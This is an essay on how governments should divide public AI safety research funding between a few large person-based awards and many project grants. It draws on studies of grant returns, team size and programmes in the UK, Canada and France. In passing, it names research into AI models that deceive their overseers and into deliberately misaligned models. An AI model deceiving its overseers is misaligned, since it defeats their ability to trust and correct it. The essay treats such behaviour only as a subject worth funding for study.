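# Star-researcher and broad-grant models for public funding of AI safety research

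## What public safety funding buys, and the two ways of dividing it

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, even when the systems are highly capable. It also includes evaluation (testing what a system can and will do) and the study of AI's effects on society. Funders define the field differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs a fund for alignment alone. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes alignment as the search for AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. Canada's public programme also covers algorithmic bias, deepfakes and inaccurate models, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026).

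A government can fund AI safety research through large, long-term awards to a few eminent people or institutes (the star-researcher model) or through smaller awards to many teams (the broad-grant model).

### Why governments pay when companies already do

AI companies do a great deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading developers and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities wrote two thirds of them, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' research on generative AI than of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each drew far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities did. Anyone arguing for public money therefore has to show what the companies' work lacks.

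Public funding can buy research on subjects that companies neglect. The companies' papers cluster on alignment and on testing before release. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of them dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. The universities' figure was 6%, so a government that paid academics to continue their current work would leave most of the gap open. *Brainrot*, a 2026 paper on AI risks that researchers overlook, argues that industry's money, computing and hiring have pulled academic research towards industry's own topics, which would help explain why the two figures are similar. If that is right, a funder has to name the neglected questions in its call for proposals.

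In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney (2024) sorted 80 papers from three companies, weighed the companies' incentives, and identified three lines of work that might move slowly without outside money: building deliberately misaligned models to study them, risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and systems that are safe by design. The sample ends in July 2024, so a funder would need to redo the analysis before relying on the list.

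A second reason is that safety knowledge is partly what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and the provider cannot easily exclude anyone. If a company publishes a reliable test for deception in AI models, its rivals can use the test for free, so the company bears the whole cost and gets only some of the benefit. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that some categories of AI research as a whole will be underfunded if commercial incentives alone guide the money, even though American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in 2024. Governments may also be tempted to wait for others to pay, which is why *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) draws on lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The argument is weaker where safety also helps sales. For example, a developer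 needs no subsidy to make its chatbot follow instructions reliably, because that makes it a better product.

Public money can also make safety research more independent. A company that studies its own product has economic and reputational reasons to play down what it finds, and it alone holds the usage logs and incident reports that would let others check. But public funding does not guarantee independence. The Alignment Project, AISI's open call for alignment research, gets roughly a fifth of its budget of about £27 million from OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the selection of projects. It also concedes that in "many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage", and gives conceptual and theoretical work as examples.

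### What the research needs

Industry pays researchers far more than any public body does. Anthropic's staff costs averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). AISI, which recruits from the same pool, advertised a research job in September 2026 at £65,000 to £145,000 (AI Security Institute 2026, *Misuse Red Team*). The first figure is an average cost across all staff and the second is a salary range for researchers, so the gap for any one person may be smaller or larger. Open research suffers when researchers leave for industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States and found that those who moved permanently from universities to industry then published 65% fewer papers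 a year.

Researchers also need compute, the computing power to train, run and study AI models. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to UK safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). A programme that relies on this pledge still needs money for salaries, because the pledge consists only of computing capacity.

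A few companies own the leading models and decide who gets access to them, so that access has no market price. In its advertisement, AISI promises staff access to several frontier models before their release. University teams seldom get this. They can pay to use released models, but Strauss and colleagues note that this access often excludes the internals that matter for safety, and that companies that do give academics access typically want to approve what they publish. A larger grant does not solve this, so a government that wants its grantees to study unreleased models has to negotiate access for them.

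The last input is speed, which matters because a finding loses value once developers have moved on to a different kind of system. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the philanthropic funder took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation of the grant. The Alignment Project took just over five months from the close of its call on 10 September 2025 (Research Connect, *AISI Alignment Project*) to its awards on 20 February 2026 (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Coefficient Giving was judging one applicant and AISI was judging more than 800, which explains at least some of the difference.

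This makes safety research unusual to fund, even compared with the rest of AI. Most public spending on AI adds to private spending aimed at the same results. If a company hires a professor away from a general AI programme, the country may still get much of the economic benefit it was paying for. But the same move can be a complete loss for a safety programme if the work becomes secret or the professor switches to building products.

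Safety funders are also unusually unsure which approach will work. OpenAI argues for "uncorrelated" outside work in case today's main methods fail as systems grow more capable, which favours funding many small teams. But some problems can't be worked on at all below a certain sum, which favours fewer, larger grants.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate technical research areas, from a list of 105, on whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. All but one of the experts rated at least one area highly on both questions. Eight areas were rated as highly important but out of reach with that funding, including supply-chain security for AI and attempts to understand a model's reasoning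 from the inside. O'Brien and colleagues think these need larger programmes lasting several years. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and some of the top-ranked areas had only three raters, so the ranking itself deserves little weight. The survey is more useful as rough evidence that small grants suit only some of the field's work.

### Two models and five choices

Concentrated funding, the general term for the star-researcher approach, gives most of the money to a few people or institutions. Broad-grant funding spreads the money over many separately chosen projects or teams. A star researcher is someone a programme funds for an exceptional record rather than for a particular project.

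In practice, each model comes with a set of other choices. A concentrated programme often uses research chairs, which are multi-year awards to named researchers who largely decide how to spend them, or block grants, which the receiving institution divides. A broad programme usually runs an open call, a published competition that any eligible team may enter. The table lists the five choices separately.

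| Choice | What "star-researcher" usually implies | What "broad-grant" usually implies |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of awards | A few very large awards | Many awards of similar size |
| Object of selection | A person or an institution | A project |
| Length | Five years or more | One to three years |
| Freedom to spend | The recipient decides | The funder approves a plan and a budget |
| Selector | The host institution or the funder's staff | Outside reviewers |

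A funding scheme can combine features from different columns. The Resolution grant goes entirely to one organisation, but $52 million of it depends on the organisation's hiring and need for compute. AISI's Challenge Fund offers smaller grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears against milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Small grants don't require such close control, and a funder could instead pay the same sum at the start and ask for one report at the end.

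Keeping the choices separate matters most when interpreting evidence. Suppose chair-holders produce better work than researchers on project grants. The cause might be that selectors picked abler people, or it might be the chair-holders' longer funding or their freedom to drop a failing idea. Only the first explanation favours giving the money to a few eminent people. The other two would support long, flexible awards for many ordinary researchers.

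Chair schemes fund selected people for years, but they can still be broad. Canada has appointed more than a hundred AI chairs, so its scheme does not depend on a few stars. Open calls can also fund well-known researchers. The Alignment Project took applications from 466 institutions and made 60 awards, three of which the AI Security Institute (AISI) described in its announcement. One went to LawZero, the non-profit founded by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the other two went to teams led by professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, although AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Three publicised awards are too few to show that the reviewers favoured fame, and funders naturally advertise their best-known winners, but these awards do show that established researchers can still win an open competition.

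### Measuring concentration

A simple measure is the share of a programme's money that goes to the tenth of recipients who receive the most. Here are two invented programmes, each with £50 million and 50 recipients.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest awards | £6.4m each, £32m in all | £1.9m each, £9.5m in all |
| Other 45 awards | £0.4m each, £18m in all | £0.9m each, £40.5m in all |
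| Average award | £1m | £1m |
| Share of the top tenth | 64% | 19% |

The average award is the same in both, so it does not measure concentration. If every recipient got the same amount, the top tenth would receive 10% of the money, the lowest share possible.

The measure leaves out people who receive nothing. A Programme C that gave £10 million each to five people and nothing to anyone else would look like the least concentrated of the three, because its awards are equal. Ranking everyone who was eligible, including those who got nothing, corrects this. If the field has 500 eligible researchers, the top 1% (five people) receive 19% of the money in Programme B, 64% in Programme A and all of it in Programme C. Block grants cause a different problem, because an institution that counts as one large recipient may divide its money among forty laboratories, so the calculation should use the amount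 each team receives to spend.

Rules on award size can largely determine how funding is divided before reviewers choose anyone. The AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* lists a maximum award of £1 million and a total of just over £27 million for the first round. With 60 awards, the six largest could total at most £6 million, or about 22% of the funding.

### Three countries and the limits of their record

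Canada funds AI chairs through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which also runs a C$27 million safety research programme. The UK awards its safety grants mainly through open calls from AISI. France gives large sums to a few university AI institutes, which appoint their own chairs.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the programmes old enough to evaluate did not aim at safety, and those that do are too new to have final results. The large Canadian and French programmes funded AI in general, and their goals were recruitment, training, publications and economic growth. Evaluating them against those goals cannot show whether anyone made AI safer. Among the safety programmes, the Alignment Project made its first awards in February 2026. CIFAR's safety programme spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025, its first year, and the AI Security Institute lists the 20 projects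 from its earliest grant scheme as still under way.

Findings from general AI programmes and other sciences therefore have to substitute for direct evidence, and some apply to AI safety better than others. Reviewers probably treat famous applicants much the same way whether or not the subject is safety. But whether a research chair keeps someone at a university depends heavily on what companies are offering that year, and most existing evaluations cover a period when companies offered much less.

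## Deciding how unequal the awards should be

The case for a few large awards depends on how much more recipients produce when they get extra money. Returns diminish if each extra pound given to the same recipient adds less output than the one before. Researchers who study this usually fit an equation of the form output = a × money^b. Here a covers everything else that makes a scientist productive, such as talent and good colleagues, and b measures how strongly output responds to money. Doubling a grant doubles the output if b is 1, but adds only 41% if b is 0.5. A value of b above 1 would mean that large grants produce more per pound than small ones, for instance because a big group can share equipment and ideas.

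The estimates below come mainly from biology and medicine, and they count papers and citations.

### What larger grants have bought

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian university researchers who held grants from the country's natural-science research council in 2002. For the number of papers, b was 0.39 in ecology, 0.40 in animal biology and 0.84 in chemistry. For papers that ranked among the most cited in their field, it was between 0.22 and 0.43. For total citations, the values were 0.73, 0.76 and 1.14, none reliably different from 1. Grant size never explained more than 28% of the differences between researchers. When a researcher's grant grew from one four-year period to the next, their number of papers did not reliably increase.

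Fortin and Currie had no data on money from outside the government funding bodies they checked. The grants they studied were also all far below $700,000 a year, the amount at which the output of American health researchers levelled off in earlier work, so the results provide little evidence about awards of several million dollars.

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, covered a much wider range. They matched C$8.1 billion in grants to 12,720 researchers in Quebec between 1998 and 2012 with the papers those researchers published. In the full data, every value of b lay between 0.08 and 0.32, which means steeply diminishing returns. They then repeated the calculation without outliers, the few researchers whose results most affected the fitted line. The table gives b for all researchers first and then without the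 outliers.

| Field | Papers | Citation rate | Top-cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 → 0.40 | 0.23 → 0.27 | 0.24 → 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 → 0.92 | 0.30 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 → 0.64 | 0.20 → 0.72 | 0.08 → 0.38 |

In natural sciences and engineering, the group closest to AI, leaving out 60 of 3,142 people changed the estimated returns to funding in top-cited papers from steeply diminishing to increasing. An estimate this sensitive to a few people is a poor basis for setting the size of an award.

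The outliers include the 20 best-funded researchers in each field. In natural sciences and engineering, those 20 held 22% of all the money. They had 40 times as much funding as their average colleague and published five times as many papers, with a slightly lower citation rate. Many of them were deans or heads of department, and Mongeon and colleagues suspect that some lent their reputations to applications while their co-applicants did the research. The calculation divided each grant equally among its applicants, so the figures may understate how much these researchers achieved with the money they actually had.

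Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, tried to measure new ideas instead of citations. They searched the papers of lead researchers on 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine for "emerging keywords", the 5% of indexing terms whose use was growing fastest in a given year. Researchers with larger grants used more of these terms, but the total kept pace with spending only for grants of up to ¥5 million (about $45,000 at ¥110 to the dollar). Schemes that gave small sums to researchers without outstanding records produced the most emerging keywords per yen.

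The method favours small grants in two ways. Ohniwa and colleagues counted only the lead researcher's papers, although large grants often support several groups, a limitation they point out themselves. They also credited each grant with everything its holder published in the next six years. A salaried professor with a ¥1 million grant would have published something anyway, so dividing all of that work by such a small grant gives a high ratio even if the grant changed nothing.

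*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which tested whether larger grants are associated with better performance. In 17 of these, larger grants showed no benefit, were associated with worse performance, or gave flat or diminishing returns above some size. The other two found a benefit but did not test whether it faded above some grant size. The 17 include both Canadian studies, so the review does not independently support them. Nearly half of the 92 papers covered medicine, and more than half covered the United States or Canada.

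The funding level at which returns fell off varied widely. At one US health institute, a laboratory gained only modestly from funding above roughly $250,000 to $300,000, and its output fell above about $750,000. At another, returns on a project diminished only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, and that the right size depends on the field and the country. A safety funder can conclude that very large awards need a specific justification, but it can't derive a dollar threshold from these findings.

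Spreading money more widely also means funding proposals that reviewers ranked lower. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did this in 2009, when a government stimulus package paid for projects that had ranked too low for regular funding. *Project Selection in NIH* found that regularly funded projects produced more papers, with more impact, and were more likely to produce the most influential ones. But the stimulus grants were smaller. At the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, the median was $1.03 million, against $1.87 million for regular grants. A 2015 study by Danthi and colleagues, included in Aagaard and colleagues' review, found that both groups earned about the same number of citations per million dollars, so the lower-ranked projects at that institute were about as good value.

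### Whether the money made the difference

If researchers with large grants are more talented than others, a simple comparison overstates the effect of the money. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) reduces this problem by comparing each laboratory with itself before and after funding. This removes permanent differences between laboratories, but the funder may still have chosen laboratories that were about to improve, which would make the money look more effective than it was. The same bias in the Canadian data would mean that returns diminish faster than the estimates suggest. Differences in cost work in the opposite direction. If holders of large grants need expensive equipment for their research, they will produce fewer papers per dollar even if they spend every dollar well.

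A cleaner comparison uses applicants who only just won or only just lost. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, did this for standard NIH grants worth about $1.7 million. Winning led to roughly one additional paper over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that many losing applicants found money elsewhere and continued their research. The result therefore reflects what happens without an award in a well-funded field with many sponsors. A safety researcher who is turned down for a grant might find a philanthropic donor or might take a job on commercial products. The grant would have made much more difference in the second case.

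*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) models how researchers would respond if a funder divided the same budget differently. It estimates that the best reallocation would raise output as much as giving every researcher about $60,000 more a year under the present division. In the model, people with more guaranteed money spend less time raising funds and more time on research. To capture the gain from reallocation, a funder would have to know who would use the money best.

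Earlier grants can be a misleading guide to who that is. In a €2 billion Dutch programme for recent PhD graduates, applicants just above the funding line received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as applicants just below it, though their review scores were almost identical. The gap arose partly because the unsuccessful applicants stopped applying. Winners from the rounds of 2000 to 2008 were also 50% more likely to be professors by 2018. Sociologists call this tendency for early success to attract further success the Matthew effect.

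British data show a similar pattern. According to *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), winners of early-career medical grants went on to raise more research income than unsuccessful applicants, but across the whole sample their academic output did not differ. Women who won did, however, gain more citations and influence in their field than women who lost. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) suggests that losing might even go with later success because failure may drive out the less determined and teach the others something. A long list of past grants partly reflects which side of a funding cutoff someone once fell on, so a safety programme that counts previous awards as evidence of excellence will carry that luck into its own awards.

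### Rare breakthroughs and small teams

A funding program's best results may matter more than its average. A government might be happy to fund forty forgettable projects if it also got one method that reliably detects deception in AI systems. Supporters of large awards often argue that outstanding people with ample money produce such results.

Fortin and Currie tested a version of this argument. The best paper of a researcher with twice the average grant would attract 58% more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average grant. But the same money could fund two researchers with average grants, and the best paper from the large grant would attract 14% fewer citations on average than the more cited of their two best papers. Two researchers with half the money each also wrote 20% more highly cited papers in total than one researcher with all of it.

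This happens because results vary so much between people that an extra attempt is worth more than a better-funded one. Suppose a £1 million project has a 5% chance of a breakthrough. Ten independent projects then have a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10), so a single £10 million project would need a 40% chance to match them. The calculation fails if the ten projects share an assumption that turns out to be false, since they would all fail together. A safety funder that spreads its money for this reason should spread it over different approaches. It should also expect the chance of success to drop as it moves down the reviewers' list, as happened with the American stimulus grants.

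A separate argument for small grants comes from research on team size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Their preprint became a very influential article in *Nature* in 2019. They measured disruption by checking whether later papers cite a study alone or together with the sources it built on. The standard form of the index is

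D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the study but none of its sources, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the sources. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, and 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. About two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same author's work in teams of different sizes.

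*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) shows that much of this result comes from the index. Larger teams list more sources, which makes a later paper that cites their study more likely to cite one of those sources too. Suppose ten later papers cite a study. If two of them also cite one of its sources, F − B is 8 − 2 = 6. If the study had listed more sources and six of the ten happened to cite one, F − B would be 4 − 6 = −2, although the study's contribution would be the same. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted sources from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of single authors, the pattern reversed.

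They also built a new index that compares a study with one source at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, it rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It is also much better than the old index at distinguishing prize-winning papers from ordinary ones. For computer science papers that later won "test of time" awards, the old index was barely better than chance. Some of the new index's success may reflect popularity, since prize-winning papers are heavily cited and heavily cited papers tend to score well on it.

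The claim that small teams produce more disruptive work was never strong evidence for AI. Wu and colleagues found consistent exceptions in computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences that the study's data left out. But Huang and Xie do not claim that adding people to a team makes its work more disruptive. Several small grants can also fund a large team. A safety funder therefore has little reason to prefer either kind of award because of team size.

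Citations are a doubtful measure of safety research. A test that a developer runs before releasing a model could prevent serious harm but attract few citations, and a popular benchmark could be cited thousands of times without making AI safer. Mongeon and colleagues say their findings do not show that equal funding is better for society. Aagaard and colleagues suspect that citation counts undervalue novel work and so understate the benefits of spreading money. But the counts also leave out things that large grants may be better at producing, such as trained researchers and tools that other groups use, so it is hard to know which approach they undervalue more.

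### A model with two researchers

Because researchers differ in ability, diminishing returns alone don't favour equal awards. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) sets out the argument for concentrating funding, which is that a small share of scientists produces much of the output and past performance predicts future performance well. A simple model shows how diminishing returns and differences in ability combine.

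With b = 0.5, the earlier equation gives a researcher's output as a·√x, where a is ability and x is money in millions of pounds. Suppose a funder has £10 million for two researchers, one with ability 3 and the other with ability 1.

| To the abler researcher | To the other | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| £9m | £1m | 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 |
| £10m | £0 | 3 × 3.16 = 9.5 |
| £5m | £5m | 4 × 2.24 = 8.9 |
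| £1m | £9m | 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 |

The split is best when an extra pound would add the same output for either researcher. That extra output is proportional to a/√x, which is equal for the two researchers when √x is proportional to ability, a. Funding should therefore be proportional to the square of ability, so a researcher with three times the ability of the other should get nine times the money.

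A nine-to-one split produces about 12% more than equal shares if the larger award goes to the abler researcher, and a third less if it goes to the other. If the funder picks the abler researcher with probability p, the expected output is 10p + 6(1 − p). This exceeds the 8.9 from equal shares only if p is above about 74%, compared with 50% for a random choice.

A funder with a rough idea of who is better can choose a split between equal shares and nine to one. At an accuracy of 74%, the best split is about £7.3 million to £2.7 million, which gives an expected output of 9.2, higher than either. At 60% it is £6 million to £4 million, and the advantage over equal shares shrinks to half a per cent. Awards should become more unequal as the funder gets better at judging applicants. Fortin and Currie found that scientists who had published influential work tended to keep doing so, but that those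 whose grants the council increased did not improve. Past papers may therefore help to identify strong researchers in an established field, but they help less in AI safety, where many applicants have short records.

The best split also depends on b. For the same two people, it is £8.1 million to £1.9 million when b = 0.25, but when b = 0.8, the abler one should get almost everything. The Quebec estimates cover this whole range, depending on the field and whether the outliers are included, so no funder can calculate an ideal split from them.

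The model can be used to check an existing programme. At the best split, one researcher produces 9 from £9 million and the other produces 1 from £1 million, so both have the same output per pound. If the people with the largest awards produce less per pound than the others, the programme has probably given them too much, however able they are. By this test, the Canadian systems were too concentrated, at least when output is measured in papers, while the regular and stimulus grants at the American heart institute were close to balanced. The test assumes that everyone's research costs about the same, so it works best for comparing researchers who do the same type of work.

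### When an award is too small to be useful

Some research cannot start below a certain sum, its minimum viable scale. Suppose each researcher in the model needs £4 million for staff and computing before producing anything, so that output is a·√(x − 4). Equal shares of £5 million now leave only £1 million each above the minimum, and total output falls to 4. Giving all £10 million to one person yields 7.3 if that person is the abler one and 2.4 if not. Choosing that person by coin toss yields 4.9 on average, more than equal shares produce. Even a funder who knew which researcher was abler could get at most 4.5 by funding both.

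Concentrating the money can therefore be right even if the funder has no idea who is best. In this model, with two candidates, funding one at random beats equal shares whenever the minimum is more than a third of the budget. With £40 million and the same £4 million minimum, equal shares would again do better, by 16 to 12. A small programme has more reason to concentrate its money than a large one that funds the same kind of work.

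If n equally promising teams share a budget X and each needs at least m, total output in the model is proportional to √(nX − n²m). This is highest when n = X/(2m), so that each team gets twice the minimum. A budget of £27 million, about the size of the Alignment Project's first round, would be best split among three teams if each needed at least £4 million. If each needed only £100,000, it would be best split among 135 teams at £200,000 each, if there were that many good applicants.

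Sharing equipment can remove much of the problem. If the £4 million pays for a computing cluster that both researchers can use, the funder pays for it once and has £6 million left to divide. Equal shares then produce 6.9, compared with 4.9 from funding one person at random. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists supercomputers among the facilities that concentrated funding makes possible and many scientists use. A government can concentrate its computing budget on shared facilities while spreading its research grants among many researchers.

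Real minimums are hard to determine. Fortin and Currie saw signs that grants below about C$16,000 to C$25,000 a year made no difference to output, though they had too little data to be sure. *Mean field game model of the impact of reductions in support* (2026) treats less than $100,000 a year in outside support as too little for an American engineering professor to run a viable research programme. For research groups, *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (2016) cites earlier estimates of a minimum of about five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence that growing further makes a group more efficient.

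A salary of £100,000 is near the middle of the range that AISI advertises. At that salary, a team of five to eight researchers costs £500,000 to £800,000 a year, excluding computing. The Alignment Project's maximum award of £1 million would employ such a team for between 15 months and two years. Doctoral students cost less, and many groups combine several grants, so these figures are closer to an upper estimate for university work.

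### Which kinds of safety research fit which case

Theoretical work on alignment is closest to the model without a minimum. A mathematician who studies whether one AI system can reliably check another needs a salary, time and a few people to talk to, and money beyond that soon stops helping. Reviewers will also find it hard to tell which theory will matter in five years, and their lower accuracy favours awards of similar size. A funder that trusts its judgement could still give a strong theorist two or three times as much as the others, perhaps by paying for assistants.

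The smallest useful award for interpretability research, which studies how a model works from the inside, depends on the model. Researchers can download open models and run many experiments with moderate computing power, so awards for a small team are often enough. Large grants are useful when a team wants to repeat a result on much bigger models or build tools for the whole field. Solving the core problems may take the larger programmes that O'Brien and colleagues recommend, but a single useful study can cost far less.

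Experiments that train large models come closest to the case with a high minimum. A team that wants to know whether a certain kind of training makes a highly capable model deceive its overseers may need to train several versions of the model and compare them. Half the money might pay only for a smaller model that is too weak to show the behaviour, which would leave the question unanswered. A funder should first find out the lowest sum that could give a usable answer, then decide how many such teams it can afford. If it can afford only one, it can reduce the risk of choosing badly by funding cheaper pilot studies by several teams and paying for the full experiment only where a pilot works.

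## Choosing between funding people and funding projects

After setting the size of an award, a funder must decide how far the recipient may depart from the original plan. Applicants for a project grant describe a question, a method and a timetable, and the funder can later check whether they delivered. A researcher with a research chair or another person-based award decides most of these things alone and can pursue an unexpected result without asking permission.

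Economists who study incentives expect funding people rather than projects to encourage riskier work. Someone who needs results within two years to keep their funding will choose a project that is sure to produce something, while someone with secure funding can continue after an early failure. But funding people gives the funder less control. If a researcher has published nothing after two years, the funder can't easily tell whether an ambitious idea failed or the researcher stopped trying.

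### Evidence from American biomedicine

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, funds biomedical researchers under the slogan "people, not projects". It gives them long appointments and great freedom to experiment, and it tolerates early failure. The NIH's standard grants have shorter review cycles and predefined goals, and a researcher whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant.

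In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but worked on NIH grants. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance of an HHMI appointment, and gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the investigators. Then they compared how much each group's output changed. For example, if investigators went from four papers a year to six while similar prize-winners went from four to five, the estimated effect would be one paper a year.

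HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more "flops", papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had published before their appointment. Their topics were newer and differed more from their earlier work.

Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign that the investigators took more risks, since a charity that had merely picked rising stars should not have produced more failures. But scientists who publish more usually have more papers of every kind, including flops. The investigators had 39% more papers and 35% more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed (1.35 ÷ 1.39 = 0.97), while the share in the top 1% rose by about 41% (1.96 ÷ 1.39). These ratios are rough because they combine separate estimates, but they are as consistent with the investigators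 being better scientists as with their taking more risks.

Selection could explain part of the result. The weighting corrects only for differences visible in a scientist's record, but HHMI's selectors also judged promise, so they may have picked people who were about to outperform their peers anyway.

HHMI also gave its investigators more money than a typical NIH grant, for longer and with fewer conditions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of freedom. It doesn't show value for money either. The investigators produced about twice as many top papers, which is a better return per dollar only if the appointment less than doubled their research funding. Everyone in the study was already an elite scientist, so a safety funder can't assume the same freedom would help an average applicant.

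In 2018, Wang, Lee and Walsh studied flexible funding using a survey of researchers in Japan. On average, papers funded by competitive project grants were more novel than those funded by block grants to universities. This did not hold for junior researchers or for women. The finding is also a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer conditions always produce more original work.

### How researchers value time and money

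In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. They offered 4,175 American professors a hypothetical grant that could fund any of their research, with a randomly chosen size between $100,000 and $2 million and length between two and ten years. Each professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger versions of current projects, or more reliable results.

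Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A researcher without a permanent job still needs to publish soon, however long the grant lasts. Longer grants also made professors less concerned with speed, which is a drawback in a field whose findings lose value quickly. Larger grants shifted professors towards expanding existing projects and away from new directions.

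Making a grant 15% to 30% longer or larger changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters mainly because it affects who applies.

They also estimated how professors trade time against money, using the formula

value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount, D is the number of years, α allows for differences between researchers, and γ measures the importance of money relative to time. They found γ to be about 0.8. The average professor would give up roughly $50,000 to have one more year to spend the rest. Someone with this preference would swap a three-year grant of $1 million for a six-year grant only if the longer one paid at least $840,000 (0.5^0.25 = 0.84).

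The extra years in this experiment came with no extra money, but among American university grants from 2000 to 2012, each additional year was associated with about $500,000 more. A five-year chair may therefore appeal to researchers mostly because it pays five years of salaries. In 2015 the NIH introduced a grant that offered more time but less money so that researchers could pursue new directions as they arose. The response was mixed, as one would expect from the survey.

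The preference for money was stronger among professors who needed expensive equipment or could easily raise funds elsewhere. If the same is true in AI safety, a team that trains large models will want a bigger grant, while a theorist with few other possible funders will care more about a longer one.

Only 3.3% of invited professors completed the survey, although their publications and grants were similar to those of non-respondents. The larger weakness is that respondents were predicting their own behaviour. They also had to pick exactly two changes, so their answers show how their priorities would shift but not whether they would get more done.

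### The Turing AI Fellowships

The Turing AI Fellowships are the UK's main person-based scheme for AI, and they cover the field in general. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, runs them with government partners. The scheme began in 2019 with five fellows at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and has since added 45 more in four tiers.

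| Tier | Intended for | Fellows | Size and length of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (2020) | Promising mid-career AI researchers | 15 | About £1.3m on average, five years |
| World-Leading Researcher (2021–2024) | Established AI researchers in the UK or willing to move there | 10 | £3m to £5m in the latest round, up to five years |
| Global (2026) | Leading AI researchers based abroad | 3 | Up to £4.5m, five years |
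| Pioneer (2026) | Established researchers from other fields | 17 | £0.5m to £2.2m, up to three years |

The World-Leading Researcher awards come closest to an HHMI appointment. UKRI's *Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* offered £3 million to £5 million per award in the third round, and the three winners shared £15 million, according to UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*. The first five fellows received £18 million from the government and £15.7 million from industry collaborators, Research Professional News reported in *Fellowships aim to have "transformative effect"*. For a safety programme, industry contributions on that scale would raise the same doubts about independence as OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project.

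*Turing AI Global Fellowships*, which sets out the terms from EPSRC, UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, lets fellows use their resources flexibly but requires updates every six months, annual reports and a mid-term review of the programme. Fellows must spend at least half their working time on the fellowship. They must also advance the state of the art in AI, so a researcher who wanted to test existing models for dangerous behaviour would have to show that the work also produced new techniques or theory.

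Few Turing AI fellows work on safety. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists the 30 people appointed up to February 2025 with their project titles. Five of the titles describe safe, robust, resilient or trustworthy AI, and none mentions alignment. Five may overstate the number of safety projects, because "robust" often just means that a system copes with noisy data. But a title written at the start of an award can miss a later move into safety.

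The 20 fellows appointed in November 2026 seem unlikely to change the proportion much. Most of UKRI's examples apply AI to other subjects, such as protein design and a million handwritten wills. One fellow will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for detecting extremely rare events.

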